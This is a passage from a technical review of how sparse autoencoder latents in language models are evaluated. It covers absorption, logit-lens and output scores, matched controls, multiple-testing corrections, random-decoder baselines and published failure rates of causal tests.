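Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, and the label "French" fits all four latents. A latent's effect depends on what it writes and on how later layers use it, but the cosine does not measure how later layers use it. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, acknowledge a similar limit to their own criteria for dictionary quality, such as a lack of redundancy. They call these criteria necessary but not sufficient for causal use, which also depends on how later layers use the latent in a particular context.

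A low cosine can indicate absorption, as in the earlier example of a number latent that does not fire on dates. Suppose numbers add (1, 0) to the activation and dates, which are also numbers, add a further (0, 1). Without absorption, a "number" latent reads and writes (1, 0), a "date" latent reads and writes (0, 1), and both fire on a date. With full absorption, the number latent reads (1, −1), so it does not fire on dates, and the date latent writes (1, 1) to supply the missing (1, 0). The reconstruction is still perfect, but each latent's cosine falls from 1 to 0.71.

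Training favours this arrangement because it needs less total activation. With decoder directions of length 1, the total on a date falls from 2 to 1.41. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves a general version for a family of weights that runs from no absorption to full absorption. All weights in the family give perfect reconstruction, and the sparsity penalty pushes training towards full absorption.

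Absorption also changes what an ablation tests, since removing the date latent now removes everything the dictionary represents about the number as well. Any effect might therefore have little to do with dates. The cosine alone is not enough to identify absorption, because two unrelated concepts whose directions happened to lie 45 degrees apart would give exactly the same weights. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to check whether the general latent fails to fire on inputs that match its label. No published study seems to relate the cosine to measured absorption or to the effects of ablating individual latents.

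### Reading the decoder direction through the logit lens

A more direct check is to apply the logit lens to the decoder direction and compare the highest-scoring tokens with the label. If the top tokens for a latent labelled "French" include "oui", "est" and "dans", the label matches the decoder direction.

After the last layer, only normalisation stands between the latent's contribution and the logits, so the list is close to the latent's real effect. At earlier layers, the lens shows only the direct effect, so it would miss the later neuron in the worked example.

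Later layers can also change how similar two latents are. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) distinguishes similarity between decoder directions from similarity between their effects on the output. For example, the decoder directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. If later layers shrink the first coordinate to a tenth, the directions become (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), which have a cosine of −0.98. Two latents with seemingly unrelated decoder directions would then have nearly opposite effects.

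Liu and Deng measured how often the lens gives a readable list. They counted a list as readable if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and in embedding, and the scores were concentrated on few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no latents passed this test in the first layers, but more than half did in the last. When they compared encoder directions with the embeddings of input tokens, many latents passed in the first layers and almost none after the first third of the model.

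The two Gemma 2 models had more readable lists in their early and late layers than in the middle. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so a decoder direction that only rebuilds the current token's embedding will also produce a readable list. The early peak may therefore reflect what the latents read, and not necessarily what the model will output next. Llama-3.1-8B uses separate matrices and has no early peak.

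The early lists in Gemma did have some meaning. In Liu and Deng's ablation test, the logit of the top listed token changed by a median of 1.36 even at layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B. Ablating the comparison latents changed it much less, but this is a weak control because nothing linked those latents to that token. KL divergence over the whole vocabulary is a fairer measure, and by that measure the median effect was still roughly 20 to 750 times as large as for the comparison latents, depending on the model and layer. Even this probably exaggerates the contrast. The comparison latents had decoder vectors of similar length, but Liu and Deng tested each pair where the first latent was most active, so the edits to the comparison latents were probably smaller.

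An unreadable list of promoted tokens is poor evidence that a latent does nothing. In Gemma's middle layers, latents with unreadable lists tended to align more strongly with the next layer's attention than latents with readable ones. Such a latent could affect which tokens the model attends to without directly promoting any output token.

### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues quantified these comparisons with two scores per latent. Both use ℓ, the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the latent's decoder direction.

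The input score asks whether the latent fires on the same tokens. The researchers took 20 to 100 sentences in which the latent was strongly active and recorded the most activating token in each. If T is the collection of those tokens, the score is

S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ ℓ}| / |T|

The output score asks whether raising the latent makes those tokens more likely. The researchers ran the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and added ten times the activation of the most active latent on that prompt to the latent under test. They then found the best-ranked token from ℓ in the model's predictions. If r is its rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary, they computed

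P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

S_out = P(steered) − P(original)

Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even rank 1,000 gives a first factor of 0.996. P(original) is also close to zero on a neutral prompt, so the output score is nearly equal to the probability of the best listed token after steering, and a single run is enough to compute it.

The two latents described earlier show the contrast. The "primary" latent, at layer 8, had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The "hair" latent, at layer 22, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

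The team scored 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, latents typically had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, they typically had high output scores and input scores near zero. In the layers between, both scores were low. Latents with two high scores were rare, and most of the sample had at least one score close to zero.

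Steering with the exceptions had odd effects. A latent at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B had an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22, and its top token was "contact". Steering with it made the model repeat "lenses", as if continuing from "contact". Arad and colleagues found that latents with high input scores generally promoted words that tend to occur alongside their top token, which may make them less useful for steering even when their output scores are high.

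A latent can have a clear label and still get a low input score. The score counts only exact matches between single tokens, so a latent for legal writing could be active on every contract and score zero. A late latent that fires reliably on the word before the one it predicts could also score low. The early peak in input scores may be partly specific to Gemma. The score compares activating tokens with the decoder's output list, which works in early layers because Gemma shares one matrix between input and output. Liu and Deng's results suggest that early latents in Llama-3.1-8B would score much lower, even if they detect tokens just as well.

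### How much filtering improves steering

Arad and colleagues then tested whether the output score predicts successful steering. They generated 50 short continuations per latent and counted how many tokens from ℓ appeared in each. Without filtering, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6. Keeping only latents with output scores above 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Keeping random sets of the same size did not change it significantly.

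Part of this gain arises because high output scores are concentrated in late layers. Latents in those layers averaged about 0.8 before any filtering, so the score helps within them too. The test is also somewhat circular, because the output score measures whether a strong push promotes the tokens in ℓ, and the success measure counts the same tokens after a similar push.

AxBench is a more independent test, because its grades do not depend on ℓ. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the original study's scores, but some of that did not come from selecting latents. Compared with their own unfiltered run, requiring an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average by 86% at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and by 21% at layer 31. A stricter threshold did not always help. At layer 20, a threshold of 0.01 did slightly worse than 0.001. The filtered average also covers only the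 concepts whose latents passed, while the competing methods were scored on every concept. The results support using the output score to discard latents that steer badly, but they are weaker evidence that latents match supervised methods.

### Weighting activations by gradients

The logit lens compares d_j with the same fixed directions on every input. A gradient compares it with the direction to which the model's output is sensitive on one input. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced GradSAE, which multiplies each latent's activation by the gradient of the model's answer with respect to that activation, then averages over the input tokens. This is the attribution for zero ablation with its sign reversed, so a positive score means the latent supports the answer. The encoder supplies the activation, and the decoder direction enters through the gradient.

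They tested it on layer 9 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, using reading-comprehension questions that the model answered correctly. They set the highest-scoring latents to zero at every token, and compared this with removing the latents with the highest average activation. The table shows the share of answers that still matched exactly.

| Latents removed | Chosen by activation × gradient | Chosen by activation |
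|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 10 | 51% | 92% |
| 30 | 38% | 75% |
| Half the number active at the last token | 31% | 53% |

The comparison is quite demanding because the most active latents usually contribute the most to the activation. Removing them was therefore probably a bigger edit, yet it did less damage. Removing the lowest-scoring latents left at least 98% of answers unchanged, so the drop does not come from running the model through the dictionary.

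Shu and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by replacing the top latents for one question with the top latents for another question about the same passage. With ten latents, the model gave the second question's answer in 8% of cases for GradSAE and 5% for the activation ranking, and larger sets worked less often. GradSAE was much better at finding latents that the answer depended on than at finding ones that could produce a different answer.

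### An informal example: latents that read a personality number

In 2026, a researcher described a small, non-peer-reviewed experiment on an online forum. The researcher had fine-tuned a Gemma 4 model on conversations whose system prompt listed five personality traits as numbers, such as 0.90 for neuroticism. Several latents tracked these numbers with correlations of up to about 0.9 and seemed to control the model's personality, but steering them produced little or no reliable change in it.

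A difference vector built from anxious and calm prompts did change the neuroticism number. The researcher ranked all the latents by how well their decoder directions aligned with that vector. The latents that tracked the neuroticism number had a median rank of 7,695, and none was in the top 32. The latents that distinguished anxious from calm text had a median rank of 70, and 11 were in the top 32. The method partly explains this second group's high ranks, since these latents and the vector both came from contrasting similar prompts.

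The researcher suggests that the number latents read the instruction and other latents carry it out. A simpler explanation is also possible, because the model was barely following the number. Across 90 replies, the neuroticism number had essentially no correlation with the neuroticism of the reply (−0.015). Either way, a latent's almost perfect correlation with a setting did not show that it controlled the behaviour the setting was meant to govern. The split was less clear for refusals, where many of the latents that detected harmful requests also aligned with the vector that controlled refusal.

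### When a comparison can replace an intervention

Researchers can occasionally prove from the weights alone that a latent has no effect, as with the causally disconnected directions in an MLP's hidden layer described in the first section. For a latent after the last layer, they can also calculate the exact effect of ablation on the logits from the stored activation, because only normalisation and one matrix multiplication remain.

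Elsewhere, these comparisons are best for deciding which latents to test. An output score threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of Arad and colleagues' latents, and scoring each latent took one run. The output score is itself measured by intervening, but with very strong steering on one neutral prompt, so a high score has the same limits as any other successful steering result. The threshold could also exclude latents that act through attention or only in particular contexts.

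Testing a claim about a whole dictionary by ablating every latent may take too much compute. A reasonable compromise is to choose a score that takes little compute, ablate a random sample of the latents that pass its threshold and another of those that fail, and report how often the score was right. The error rate would apply only to that dictionary and readout, so someone working on another layer would need to measure it again.

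## Controls that a causal test needs

Ablating a latent can lower the correct token's logit even if the latent's label is wrong. The edit might be large enough to damage the model in any direction, or the latent might have been picked from several thousand because its effect was large by chance. A control tests one of these explanations by making a comparison that would show the same effect if that explanation were right.

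### Latents of similar frequency and strength

Every active latent contributes to the activation, so removing almost any of them changes the model's predictions a little. A matched control shows how much change to expect from removing a comparable latent. It is active about as often and as strongly as the tested latent but has a different label. If the tested latent is labeled "French" and ablating either latent lowers the logit of "oui" by the same amount, the label does not explain the effect. A latent picked at random without matching is a weak control because it will usually be inactive on the test inputs, so ablating it will have no effect.

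*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) applied this control to TopK dictionaries for two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The researchers labelled each latent with the next token that was most over-represented where the latent was active, and took the 150 most strongly associated latents from each dictionary. They then ablated each latent and computed

S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_other) / SE

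where ΔL_C is the rise in loss at positions where the labelled token comes next, ΔL_other is the rise at all other positions, and SE is the standard error of the difference. A latent passed if S exceeded 1.96 and ΔL_C was positive.

Of the 405 latents that could be tested and matched, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of the controls. The pass rate ranged from 24% to 58% across dictionaries. This is good evidence that a strong association is informative about a latent's effect, but the controls are weaker than they look. They had similar overall activity but different labels, so they were probably inactive at most positions where the labelled token came next, and ablating an inactive latent changes nothing. A stricter control is a latent that is active at the same positions, as in Liu and Deng's attention experiment.

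The other 55% might have no specific effect, or the test might have missed it. To check, the researchers ran positive controls, which are edits that should pass the test. They ablated the direction to which the labelled token's logit was most sensitive, according to its gradient. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these directions but only 40% of the latents, so missed effects probably don't explain most of the failures. They could still explain some, since a latent's effect may be weaker than the gradient direction's. In Pythia-410M, the positive controls often had the wrong effect, so they could not validate the test.

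The researchers also activated latents where they were normally inactive. 65% of them passed this test, and 70% passed at least one of the two. Failing one test is therefore weak evidence that a latent has no causal effect.

### Edits of equal size

Edits to two equally common latents can still differ greatly in size, especially in steering. Suppose the final vector at some position is (3, 0, 0). The model divides this vector by its length, then multiplies the first coordinate by 10 to get the correct answer's logit, which is 10. A researcher suspects that a latent labelled "doubt" makes the model less confident, and steers with it by adding 4 units along (0, 1, 0). The control is another latent, steered at the same multiple of its own maximum activation, which adds only 1 unit along (0, 0, 1).

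| Edit | Length | New logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Doubt" latent, along (0, 1, 0) | 4 | 6.0 | −4.0 |
| Control latent, along (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| Control latent, equal length | 4 | 6.0 | −4.0 |
| A latent along (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 4 | 1.8 | −8.2 |

When the edits have the same length, the "doubt" latent has the same effect as the control. Without length matching, its effect is eight times as large. Both latents lower the logit by making the vector longer, so that normalisation shrinks its existing components, and neither writes to the coordinate that determines the answer. The latent in the last row does write against the answer, and its effect is still twice the control's when the edits have the same length.

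Dividing each effect by the length of the edit would not have solved the problem. The effect is not proportional to the length, so the "doubt" latent would score −1.0 per unit and the control −0.5. Guo and colleagues found that latents chosen by attribution kept their advantage over those chosen by correlations, rank tests or probe slopes after this kind of division. That makes edit size a less likely explanation for the advantage, but matching the lengths would be a better test.

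The simplest control is a random direction of equal length. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a uniformly random direction mostly misses the directions with the most variation, so sampling directions with the same covariance as real activations gives a stricter control. In ablation tests, removing an active latent usually shortens the activation, while subtracting a random direction usually lengthens it. A better control for ablation is to remove the same length from another active latent, provided that latent contributes at least that much.

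### Unrelated tasks

If an ablation raises the loss by 0.30 on French text and by 0.28 on English text, its effect is not specific to French. The S score above checks for this by subtracting the effect at other positions. But most latents are inactive at most of those positions, so ablating them there has no effect, and even a latent with a broad effect could pass.

A more demanding test uses inputs where the latent is active but the claimed behaviour is not involved. For example, if a "French" latent supposedly helps the model translate into French, we could check whether ablating it also hurts its answers to arithmetic questions written in French. Steering edits every position whether or not the latent is active, so any unrelated task can reveal its side effects. For both ablation and steering, we need a more sensitive measure than accuracy on the comparison task.

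### Choosing and testing on separate prompts

Testing latents on new prompts matters more as the number of candidates grows. Suppose a researcher ablates 10,000 latents that all do nothing, and measures each effect with a standard error of 0.1. The largest measured effect will typically be almost 0.4. On new prompts, the same latent's expected effect is zero.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used three separate sets of text: 60% to train the dictionaries, 20% to label the latents and 20% to test them. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which applies dictionaries to a physics model, also uses separate data and classifies latents by the tests they pass. A latent is a "candidate" if it ranks highly for a concept on one set of data. It is "validated" if the association holds on a second set and exceeds that of matched controls, and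 "causal" only if it then passes intervention tests. The researchers fixed the rules for each step so that they could not adjust the criteria to suit a favourite latent.

New prompts are a weak check if they are nearly identical to the old ones. If every prompt has the form "The capital of X is", holding out some of the countries tests whether the effect extends to new countries, but not whether it holds when the wording changes.

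### Correcting for thousands of tests

If each test has a 5% false-positive rate, testing 10,000 inert latents will produce about 500 false positives. Enkhbayar (2025) points out in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* that ablating or steering each latent does not remove this problem.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false positive to at most 5%, but it can miss many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported latents. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05k/m, and reports the first k latents.

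For example, suppose five latents have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30. The Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure keeps the first three. Bonferroni would keep only the first, and an uncorrected test would keep the first four.

Cho and colleagues applied Benjamini–Hochberg to whole layers, so their significant results do not identify which individual latents have an effect.

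Enkhbayar proposes a different method, Model-X knockoffs, which generates a synthetic copy of each latent. The copy relates to the other latents as the original does but has no additional connection to the outcome. The researcher keeps the latents whose association with the outcome is stronger than their copies' by a margin that controls the false discovery rate. This can reduce chance associations, but the researcher still needs to ablate the selected latents to show that they affect the output.

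### Checking results before the experiment ends

Researchers often check results as they arrive and stop when the effect seems clear, which invalidates an ordinary significance test. Testing at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points during data collection, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts statistical methods that allow unlimited checking. The researcher first states the claim as the average of a score between 0 and 1 over a specified set of inputs and interventions. With n independent measurements and an error rate of δ, a standard interval extends

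√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

on either side of the measured average. To make it valid at every n simultaneously, Asiaee replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²). These smaller error rates add up to δ over all possible stopping points. With 1,000 measurements and δ = 0.05, the margin grows from 0.043 to 0.095, which is the price of being able to stop at any time.

A method based on betting reduced the number of measurements needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments. For each candidate value of the average, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and places bets that pay off if the true average is different. If the candidate is correct, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so reaching 20 is grounds for rejecting the candidate.

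Asiaee's method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. They draw some interventions from the original distribution and weight every result to correct for the uneven sampling, so the average still applies to the original claim. The experiments used digit-recognition networks and groups of attention heads in GPT-2 Small, but the statistics aren't specific to those components.

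*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) applies the betting approach to latents. Each latent has its own running total of evidence, called an e-process, which grows as paired runs with and without the ablation show an effect. A version of Benjamini–Hochberg for these totals, called e-BH, then selects the latents to report. It controls the false discovery rate however the latents' results depend on one another, which is useful because latents from one dictionary are tested on the same prompts. Reporting k of 89 latents at a 5% false discovery rate requires each of the k to have a total of at least 1,780/k.

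This method found six latents among 89 candidates on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, and five of them had published interpretations that fitted the task. Model-X knockoffs found none, possibly because Khera's version assumed normally distributed activations, which is a poor fit for sparse latents. Khera's method made no false discoveries in ten runs on artificial data with known answers, but it was more likely to find latents with large effects than those with small ones.

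These methods protect against chance results, but not against a real effect unrelated to the latent's label. Given enough prompts, a latent whose ablation slightly damages everything the model does will pass a test for a nonzero effect. To protect against both, we can ablate the latent and a matched control on each prompt, score 1 if the latent's effect is larger and 0 otherwise, and use the sequential test to check whether the average score is above 0.5.

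### Dictionaries with random directions

The controls so far compare latents or directions within one trained dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues asked instead whether the results depend on training the dictionary's directions at all. Their paper, first posted in February 2026 and later revised, compares ordinary dictionaries with the three restricted versions mentioned in the first section:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the autoencoder learns.
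- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

Each version was trained on 500 million tokens of web text, with the same data order and settings. The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. The table shows averages over three random seeds for BatchTopK dictionaries with 160 active latents per token. The causal editing score is the combined RAVEL score.

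| Dictionary | Variance explained, Gemma layer 12 | Causal editing, Gemma layer 12 | Causal editing, Gemma layer 19 | Causal editing, Llama-3-8B layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The paper's main comparison of 0.73 against 0.72 comes from the soft-frozen version. With a fully frozen decoder, the layer 12 scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.59, depending on the autoencoder design and the random starting directions. A separate sweep over the number of active latents gave 0.57 to 0.62.

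Soft-frozen directions are only partly random, because training can turn them toward a feature. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start, and in 2,304 dimensions almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the constrained latents have almost no chance of matching a given feature's direction exactly, but a partial match can still be useful. When they raised the required cosine to 0.95, which limits the cosine with a perpendicular direction to about 0.31, the score fell only to 0.68. A small learned component therefore seems to account for much of the difference from a fully frozen decoder.

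The similar scores at layer 19 and in Llama are not very informative, because even the trained dictionaries barely improved on a trivial edit, which can score about 0.5. Across all settings, fully trained dictionaries had significantly higher causal-editing scores in 20 of 30 comparisons. The other ten are weak evidence that the dictionaries are equally good, because there were only three seeds.

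#### Why an earlier test found a large difference

Makelov and colleagues had tried a frozen decoder on the indirect-object task in 2024. For editing, task-specific dictionaries with a frozen decoder worked about as well as general ones but much worse than ordinary task-specific ones. In the later study, too, a fully frozen decoder did worse than ordinary training, so the two results conflict less than they first seem to.

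The tests also differ in how easily random directions can pass. Makelov and colleagues allowed only two, four or six changes when editing with task-specific dictionaries. They warned that editing is trivial if activations are written as dense sums of random directions and an edit can change many terms in the sum. RAVEL's learned mask does not limit the number of changes.

A rough calculation for the Gemma dictionaries shows how much the number of selected latents matters. Among 73,728 random directions, the one closest to a required edit has a cosine of about 0.09 with it and covers less than 1% of its squared length. Six well-chosen directions cover around 5%, but 160 could cover about 70%. The latents in a RAVEL mask can't be chosen this freely, because they must be active and the same set must be used for every entity. Even so, a limit of six latents would probably have separated the random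 dictionaries from the trained ones much more clearly.

The comparison with general dictionaries is harder to interpret because Makelov and colleagues trained the frozen-decoder dictionaries on indirect-object prompts, which may have compensated for the random decoder directions. A general dictionary with a frozen decoder would have been a fairer baseline, but they did not report one.

#### Did the dictionary learn little, or can the benchmark not tell?

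The near-equal scores may mean that ordinary training finds few of the model's real features. Korznikov and colleagues found support for this using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, but its advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions again did nearly as well as the trained one. These recovery rates may therefore not apply to real models.

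The other interpretation is that the benchmark cannot distinguish good directions from mediocre ones. This is clearly true at layer 19 and in Llama, where all the scores were close to 0.5. At layer 12 the benchmark distinguished trained dictionaries from fully frozen ones, and the supervised score of 0.87 in *SAEBench* suggests that a better dictionary could have scored higher. The layer 12 results suggest that learning the directions helps, but that a RAVEL score cannot show how closely they match the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

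They recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new dictionary design, evaluating them on the same metrics with several seeds, and reporting the gap on each metric separately. Each dictionary took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU. The same baselines could help test claims about individual latents. A researcher could choose latents with equally convincing labels from a trained dictionary and a frozen one, then run the same ablations on both groups. If both groups pass equally often, passing is not evidence that training found the directions the model uses.

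## How often interpretable latents fail causal tests

Published failure rates for interpretable latents range from under 10% to over 99%. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) alone reports rates of 77%, 9% and 14%. The rate depends on which latents a study counts, what test it runs, which readout it measures, how large an effect it requires and which dictionary it uses.

| Study | Latents counted | What counts as failure | Model | Failed |
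|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* | Strongly associated with one next token | Ablation has no specific effect on that token's loss | Pythia-160M and 410M | About 223 of 405 (55%) |
| Hoang and colleagues | Active on in-context tasks | Ablation effects do not share one direction | Gemma-2-2B | 236 of 239 (99%) |
| Hoang and colleagues | Involved in recalling facts | Same | Gemma-2-2B | 10,607 of 10,632 (99.8%) |
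| Khera | Candidates on the indirect-object task | Too little evidence of an ablation effect | GPT-2 Small | 83 of 89 (93%) |
| Arad and colleagues | Random | Output score below 0.01 | Gemma-2-2B and 9B | About 60% |
| Cho and colleagues | Single-word latents, tested by layer | Ablation lowers the word's logit no more than controls do | Five models | 30 of 208 layers (14%) |
| Bal, first run | Closest match to each known feature | Latent never fires on the feature | Toy model, weak dictionary | 17 of 22 (77%) |
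| Bal, first run | Same | Same | Toy model, good dictionary | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| Bal, rerun | Same, if the match is close | Same | Toy model, weak dictionary | 3 of 18 (17%) |
| Bal, rerun | Same, if the match is close | Same | Toy model, good dictionary | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| Bal | Close matches to hand-written concepts | Latent never fires on the concept | GPT-2 Small | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* | Labels confirmed on new data | Ablation does not affect the predicted direction | Physics model | 3 of 3 |
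| Same study | Two of the same latents | Ablation does not affect the predicted error | Physics model | 0 of 2 |

Averaging these rows would be meaningless. Hoang and colleagues tested whether an effect was uniform, so a latent could fail their test even if the model depended on it. Khera's 83 may include latents with real effects that were too small to establish.

Changing the test or the threshold can greatly change the failure rate. In *Null Controls*, the rate falls from 55% to 30% if a latent can pass by either ablation or activation. If Cho and colleagues had required a logit change of at least 0.1, more than half of the latents would have failed in six of their seven combinations of model and dictionary.

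### Latents that match a feature but never fire on it

Researchers don't know the true features of a real language model, so Bal built a toy network with known ones. It compresses 32 artificial features into eight numbers and reconstructs them. The network learned to represent only 22 of the features.

Bal trained two TopK dictionaries of 128 latents on the eight numbers. One kept four latents active per input, and the other kept 13, a deliberately poor choice because an average input contains only 1.6 features. Bal matched each feature to the latent whose decoder direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity to it. Bal then presented each feature alone, ablated the matched latent, and compared the fall in that feature's output with the average change in the other outputs.

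In the good dictionary, the median ablation affected the matched feature 169 times as much as the other features. In the weak dictionary, the median effect was zero because 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired in 500 samples of their feature. Across both dictionaries, the cosine correlated at 0.657 with the logarithm of the ratio between the effect on the matched feature and the effect on the others, so a closer match made a specific effect more likely but did not guarantee it.

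The abstract overstates the result when it describes the 17 as 77% of the features that passed a standard bar, a cosine of at least 0.90. On average, only 11% of features, or about two out of 22, passed in the weak configuration, and the paper names only one of the 17 as having passed.

Bal then repeated the experiment with settings that make the computation exactly reproducible on one system. The good dictionary again had two inert latents out of 22. In the weak dictionary, 18 features now met the threshold, and only three of their matched latents never fired. On Windows the count was four of 19, because small rounding differences changed the result for one borderline latent. The median ablation in the weak dictionary now affected its own feature 68 times as much as the others.

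Bal attributes the new counts to the network converging to different weights. But the share of features that met the threshold rose from 11% to 82%, while results in the first experiment had varied by only about six percentage points between random seeds. The figure of 17 out of 22 is therefore unreliable even for this toy model.

The rerun also showed why the good dictionary had inert latents. The network had stored some pairs of features as opposite directions on the same axis. Suppose feature 1 is (1, 0), feature 8 is (−1, 0), and a latent has (1, 0) as both its encoder and decoder direction. Its cosine is 1 with feature 1 and −1 with feature 8, so it seems to match both perfectly if we ignore the sign. But feature 8 gives the latent a negative input, which the encoder sets to zero, so ablating the latent has no effect on feature 8.

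This explains all five inert latents in the rerun on Bal's reference system. Steering still worked on them. When Bal forced the latent in one pair to a negative value, the output for the opposite feature rose 310 times as much as the other outputs changed. The encoder can't produce a negative value, so this is another case where successful steering doesn't show that the model uses the latent that way.

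These failures come from the matching method, and they are weak evidence about labels based on activating text. Someone who labelled the latent in the example by its activating inputs would name it after feature 1, and ablating the latent does affect feature 1. The audit is good evidence against using a latent's decoder direction alone to decide what it represents.

Bal also tried the method on a public dictionary for GPT-2 Small. Because there were no known features to match, Bal wrote eight prompts with and eight without each of 83 concepts, and used the difference between the two sets' average activations as the concept's direction. Only seven concepts had a latent whose cosine similarity with that direction was at least 0.5, and one of those latents never fired on its concept. With only seven latents, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from under 1% to 58%.

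### One latent, two readouts

The neutrino study tests latents that have much better labels. Its model predicts the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in IceCube, a detector buried in Antarctic ice. The part of the model that outputs the direction, called a head, receives only a single vector of 256 numbers, so all the information used in the prediction must pass through that vector.

One latent fires on bright events with little noise. It separated these from dim, noisy events with a score of 0.91 on new data (0.5 is chance). Ablating it shifted the average error in the predicted direction by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for latents that fire about as often. Replacing the whole vector with its average changed the prediction by 56°. The equivalent latent had a negligible effect in all four dictionaries the researchers trained from different random starting points.

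Redundancy is an unlikely explanation, because ablating all 194 latents whose activity fell steadily as events became noisier changed the error by only 0.02°. Ablating the same kind of group had little effect in two of the other three dictionaries. In the remaining one, it changed the error by about 10° because the group included a latent that was important for reconstructing activations in general. Copying values from clean events into noisy ones did not affect the predicted direction.

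The latent with the largest effect had no clear label. Its average activation rose with brightness, but it barely separated bright events from dim ones (0.53). Ablating it or its equivalent in each of the four dictionaries shifted the error by 11.6° to 14.8°. The latent was active on 41% of events, so some of the effect may be general damage from a large edit.

The researchers also trained four dictionaries to preserve the predicted direction. These contained 39 latents whose removal affected the prediction more than the controls did, but none had a label that passed the study's checks. The checks covered only a list of physical quantities such as brightness, depth and direction, so some of these latents may have a meaning that nobody tested.

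The result changed when the researchers trained a second head on the same vector to predict the size of the direction error. Ablating the bright-event latent raised the predicted error by about 36%, calculated after adding one degree to both the before and after values. The effect was far larger than the controls' in all four dictionaries. The increase makes physical sense because the model should predict larger errors for dim, noisy events.

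Under the same ablation, the latent therefore fails the causal test for one readout and passes it for the other. A language model performs many tasks, so a study that tests latents on only one will probably overestimate how many latents the model never uses.

### Whether more interpretable dictionaries steer better

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained and compared 90 whole dictionaries, using five autoencoder designs and six levels of sparsity on each of Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B. They scored interpretability by how well another language model could use a latent's label to predict which new passages would activate the latent. They scored steering on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, using 100 labelled latents from each dictionary.

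They measured agreement between the two scores with Kendall's τb, which is based on how often the more interpretable dictionary in a pair also steers better. It is 1 if this holds for every pair, −1 if the reverse holds for every pair, and about 0 if the scores are unrelated. They found a τb of 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable dictionary steered better in about 65% of pairs.

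Some of this association may come from sparsity. When Wang and colleagues compared only dictionaries with similar numbers of active latents, the average τb fell to 0.165, with an interval that included zero. τb was 0.54 among dictionaries with about 50 active latents per token and −0.22 among those with about 520.

They then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the log probability of the model's most likely next token. A fall in probability from 0.50 to 0.25, for example, is a change of log 2, or 0.69. Latents that caused a large change in either direction became candidates for steering. The table compares steering scores for latents selected this way, latents selected by Arad and colleagues' output score, and latents with no selection.

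| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting by confidence clearly helped, although the scores stayed low on a scale that goes up to 2. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several groups of latents for each dictionary and kept the one that steered best. The 52.52% improvement they report over the output score is the difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. Based on the table, the relative improvements are 41%, 37% and 13%.

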